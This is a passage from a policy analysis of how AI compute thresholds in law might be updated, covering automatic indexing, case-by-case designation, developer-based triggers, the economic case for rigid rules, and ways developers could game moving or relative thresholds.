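This removes the political difficulty of starting a revision and leaves opponents to organize against it. How well it overcomes deadlock depends on who can reject the number. In the earlier example, Parliament wants to lower a threshold of 3 × 10^25 and the Council wants to raise it to 10^26. Suppose the technical body proposes 5 × 10^25. If either institution can reject the proposal alone, Parliament will do so. If they can reject it only together, the number takes effect, because the Council prefers it to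 the current threshold and won't join Parliament in rejecting it. Requiring joint rejection would take away a veto Parliament has today, so Parliament might never agree to the procedure.

An automatic update also fails when people benefit from rejecting it publicly. Under a 1989 law, members of Congress get a yearly pay adjustment unless they vote to refuse it. They refused every increase scheduled from 2010 to 2025, so their pay stayed at $174,000. A legislature might similarly refuse to raise a compute threshold in a year when an AI system had caused an accident, even if the increase was justified on technical grounds. It would accept a lower threshold more easily, because few voters would notice the cost to newly covered developers.

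### Case-by-case designation

A regulator can keep an imperfect threshold and handle exceptions individually, as the EU Commission can by designating a model that falls below its threshold. In the three-year example, the Commission could designate the distilled hacking model without extending the duties to every developer of a similar size. Because the general threshold would stay the same, the decision would affect only one company and require evidence about only one model.

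Designation works much less well when a threshold is wrong for dozens of models. If each case took one official three months, ten officials working on nothing else could handle 40 cases a year. A developer can also hire lawyers to contest its own case, so it has more influence over a designation than over a formula that applies to everyone.

### A trigger based on the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that even frequent, expert updates can make compute thresholds work, given the growing role of reinforcement learning and inference. They would instead apply the duties to companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research and development or on compute. They estimate that only five to ten US companies build frontier systems.

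A developer-based trigger avoids the question of which operations belong to which model. It would cover a small distilled model if a large developer made it. The regulator could also look at work unrelated to a particular model's size, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for employees who might sabotage important systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this approach with financial services and insurance, where regulators often supervise companies because their products change quickly.

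Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suits abilities that appear first in expensive frontier systems, but it would miss a dangerous model from a small company, such as the hacking model if an independent start-up had distilled it. A spending threshold could also cover a bank that spends heavily on ordinary machine learning. The trigger might therefore need to specify frontier AI, which would bring back some of the problems of definition.

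The choice of financial measure also affects which developers a threshold covers. California's SB 53 uses a revenue test of $500 million for its strictest duties. According to Maldonado, New York adopted California's language in 2026 and an Illinois law matches it. A spending test would cover a start-up that has raised $2 billion but sells nothing, while a revenue test would not. Both tests contain a dollar figure that will become outdated. A developer whose revenue triples each year grows from $100 million to $500 million in about 18 months.

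Companies might also divide their work among subsidiaries or partners to stay below a threshold. Casper and colleagues define a developer to include separate legal entities in a formal partnership, which would stop the simplest version of this. They also propose separate triggers for cost and compute, and each figure can reveal errors in the other. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but its invoice will show what they cost.

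### The case for a rigid rule

Every update gives companies and politicians another chance to demand something. A rule that is hard to change gives them fewer chances, and a developer can plan a data center or testing team around it. *Legal Institutions, Innovation and Growth* (Anderlini, Felli and colleagues, 2011) describes research by Comin and Hobijn suggesting that new technologies replace old ones more slowly where legislators have more flexibility, because companies can more easily lobby to protect the old technology.

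Anderlini and colleagues argue that rigidity can be valuable even if nobody lobbies. In their model, a company first decides how much to spend on research, and benevolent lawmakers then decide how strictly to regulate the result. Before the research, lawmakers want to promise leniency because it makes innovation more profitable. Once the company has made its discovery, leniency can no longer encourage that research, so they regulate strictly to protect the public. The company expects them to break the promise, so it does less research.

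Suppose the old technology costs the public 10 under a strict law, and the new one would cost only 1. A lenient law doubles both costs but also doubles the chance of discovering the new technology, from 40 to 80 percent. The expected cost to the public is:

- 6.4 if lawmakers decide afterward, because they always choose the strict law (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 10);
- 5.6 if they commit permanently to the lenient law (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20);
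- 4.0 if they start with the lenient law and can tighten it at a cost of 2 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12).

Changeable law works best here because its revision cost is moderate. At a revision cost of 2, lawmakers would tighten the law if the research failed, which would save 10, but not if it succeeded, which would save only 1. The company can therefore trust the promise of leniency. It couldn't if revision cost nothing, because lawmakers would then tighten the law even after a success. A prohibitive revision cost would leave the public with the lenient law even if the research failed.

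In the paper, rigidity has this advantage only at an early stage, when a technology is still relatively unproductive and harmful. Later, as innovation makes leniency the right policy, flexible law does better because lawmakers can treat old and new technologies differently. For a mature technology, the two systems give the same result. Even at the early stage, lawmakers under a rigid system may encourage too much research because they can choose only one law.

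Anderlini and colleagues did not test these predictions with data, and two of their assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. They assume that every innovation leaves the public better off, which people worried about catastrophic risks dispute. They also assume that the law strongly affects how much companies invest. Testing and security duties may affect a start-up's investment, but they cost a leading developer little compared with its training runs.

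The model also supports a stronger case against discretion than against updating. Under its ideal law, lawmakers choose in advance different provisions for different states of technology. The paper rules this out for a rigid system because lawmakers can't describe future technologies accurately. An indexed threshold is a crude version of that ideal law, since lawmakers commit to the index before developers invest but the threshold still changes.

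The effect of a fixed threshold also changes as training runs grow, even if no one amends it. In the three-year example, 10^25 FLOP falls from a tenth of the largest run to less than a thousandth. Developers benefit from being able to predict whether a planned model will exceed the number, but they can't predict as easily how strictly an overstretched regulator will enforce it, or whether lawmakers will suddenly change it after years of neglect. A published schedule of thresholds would be as easy to plan around as a fixed number, provided lawmakers kept to it.

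### Gaming, secret runs and control of the index

Any numerical threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Pistillo and colleagues mention proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold so regulators can detect developers who split up a project or outsource part of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the resulting audits could burden companies and distract officials without making anyone safer.

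When a threshold moves, developers may be able to avoid duties by choosing when to release a model. If the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and rises smoothly, tripling each year, a company with a model at 2 × 10^25 can escape the duties by waiting less than eight months. If the threshold is falling, developers have a reason to release models early, possibly before finishing their own tests. Holding each model to the threshold in force when its training began would remove most of this incentive, although developers could still choose when to begin training.

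Under a relative threshold, a company can benefit from overstating its compute. Suppose the threshold is one-tenth of the compute used for the company's largest model. If that model used 10^28 FLOP, a second model that used 1.2 × 10^27 would exceed the threshold. Overstating the largest model's compute by 30 percent would raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^27 and exempt the second model. Auditors usually look for compute that a developer has left out, but here they would also have to look for compute that it reported but didn't use.

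Secret training runs cause a different error, making a relative threshold too low. If the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the regulator will set the threshold at 5 × 10^25. But if someone has secretly used 2 × 10^27, the threshold should be four times higher. The lower threshold is safer for the public but unfair to developers who shouldn't be covered. Mandatory reporting would help only within the regulator's jurisdiction, and the largest run may be foreign or military. The law would also have to specify whether foreign runs count.

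Publishing a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would also reveal that run's size, even if it was reported confidentially, because anyone could multiply the threshold by ten. A regulator could hide the exact size by publishing only rounded thresholds, such as 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, but the threshold would then change in larger jumps.

Whoever calculates the index gains much of the power that legislators give up. For an efficiency index, choosing a mathematics test over a hacking test could change the rate and therefore which companies the law covers. Developers have the best data on their own efficiency gains, and those that want the threshold to stay high could understate them. Maldonado wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and regularly update a capability-based definition in consultation with the private sector. The center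 would bring expertise, but companies would be advising on which of their own models to regulate. Publishing the formula and the data behind it would let outsiders check the result, but developers keep some of those data secret.
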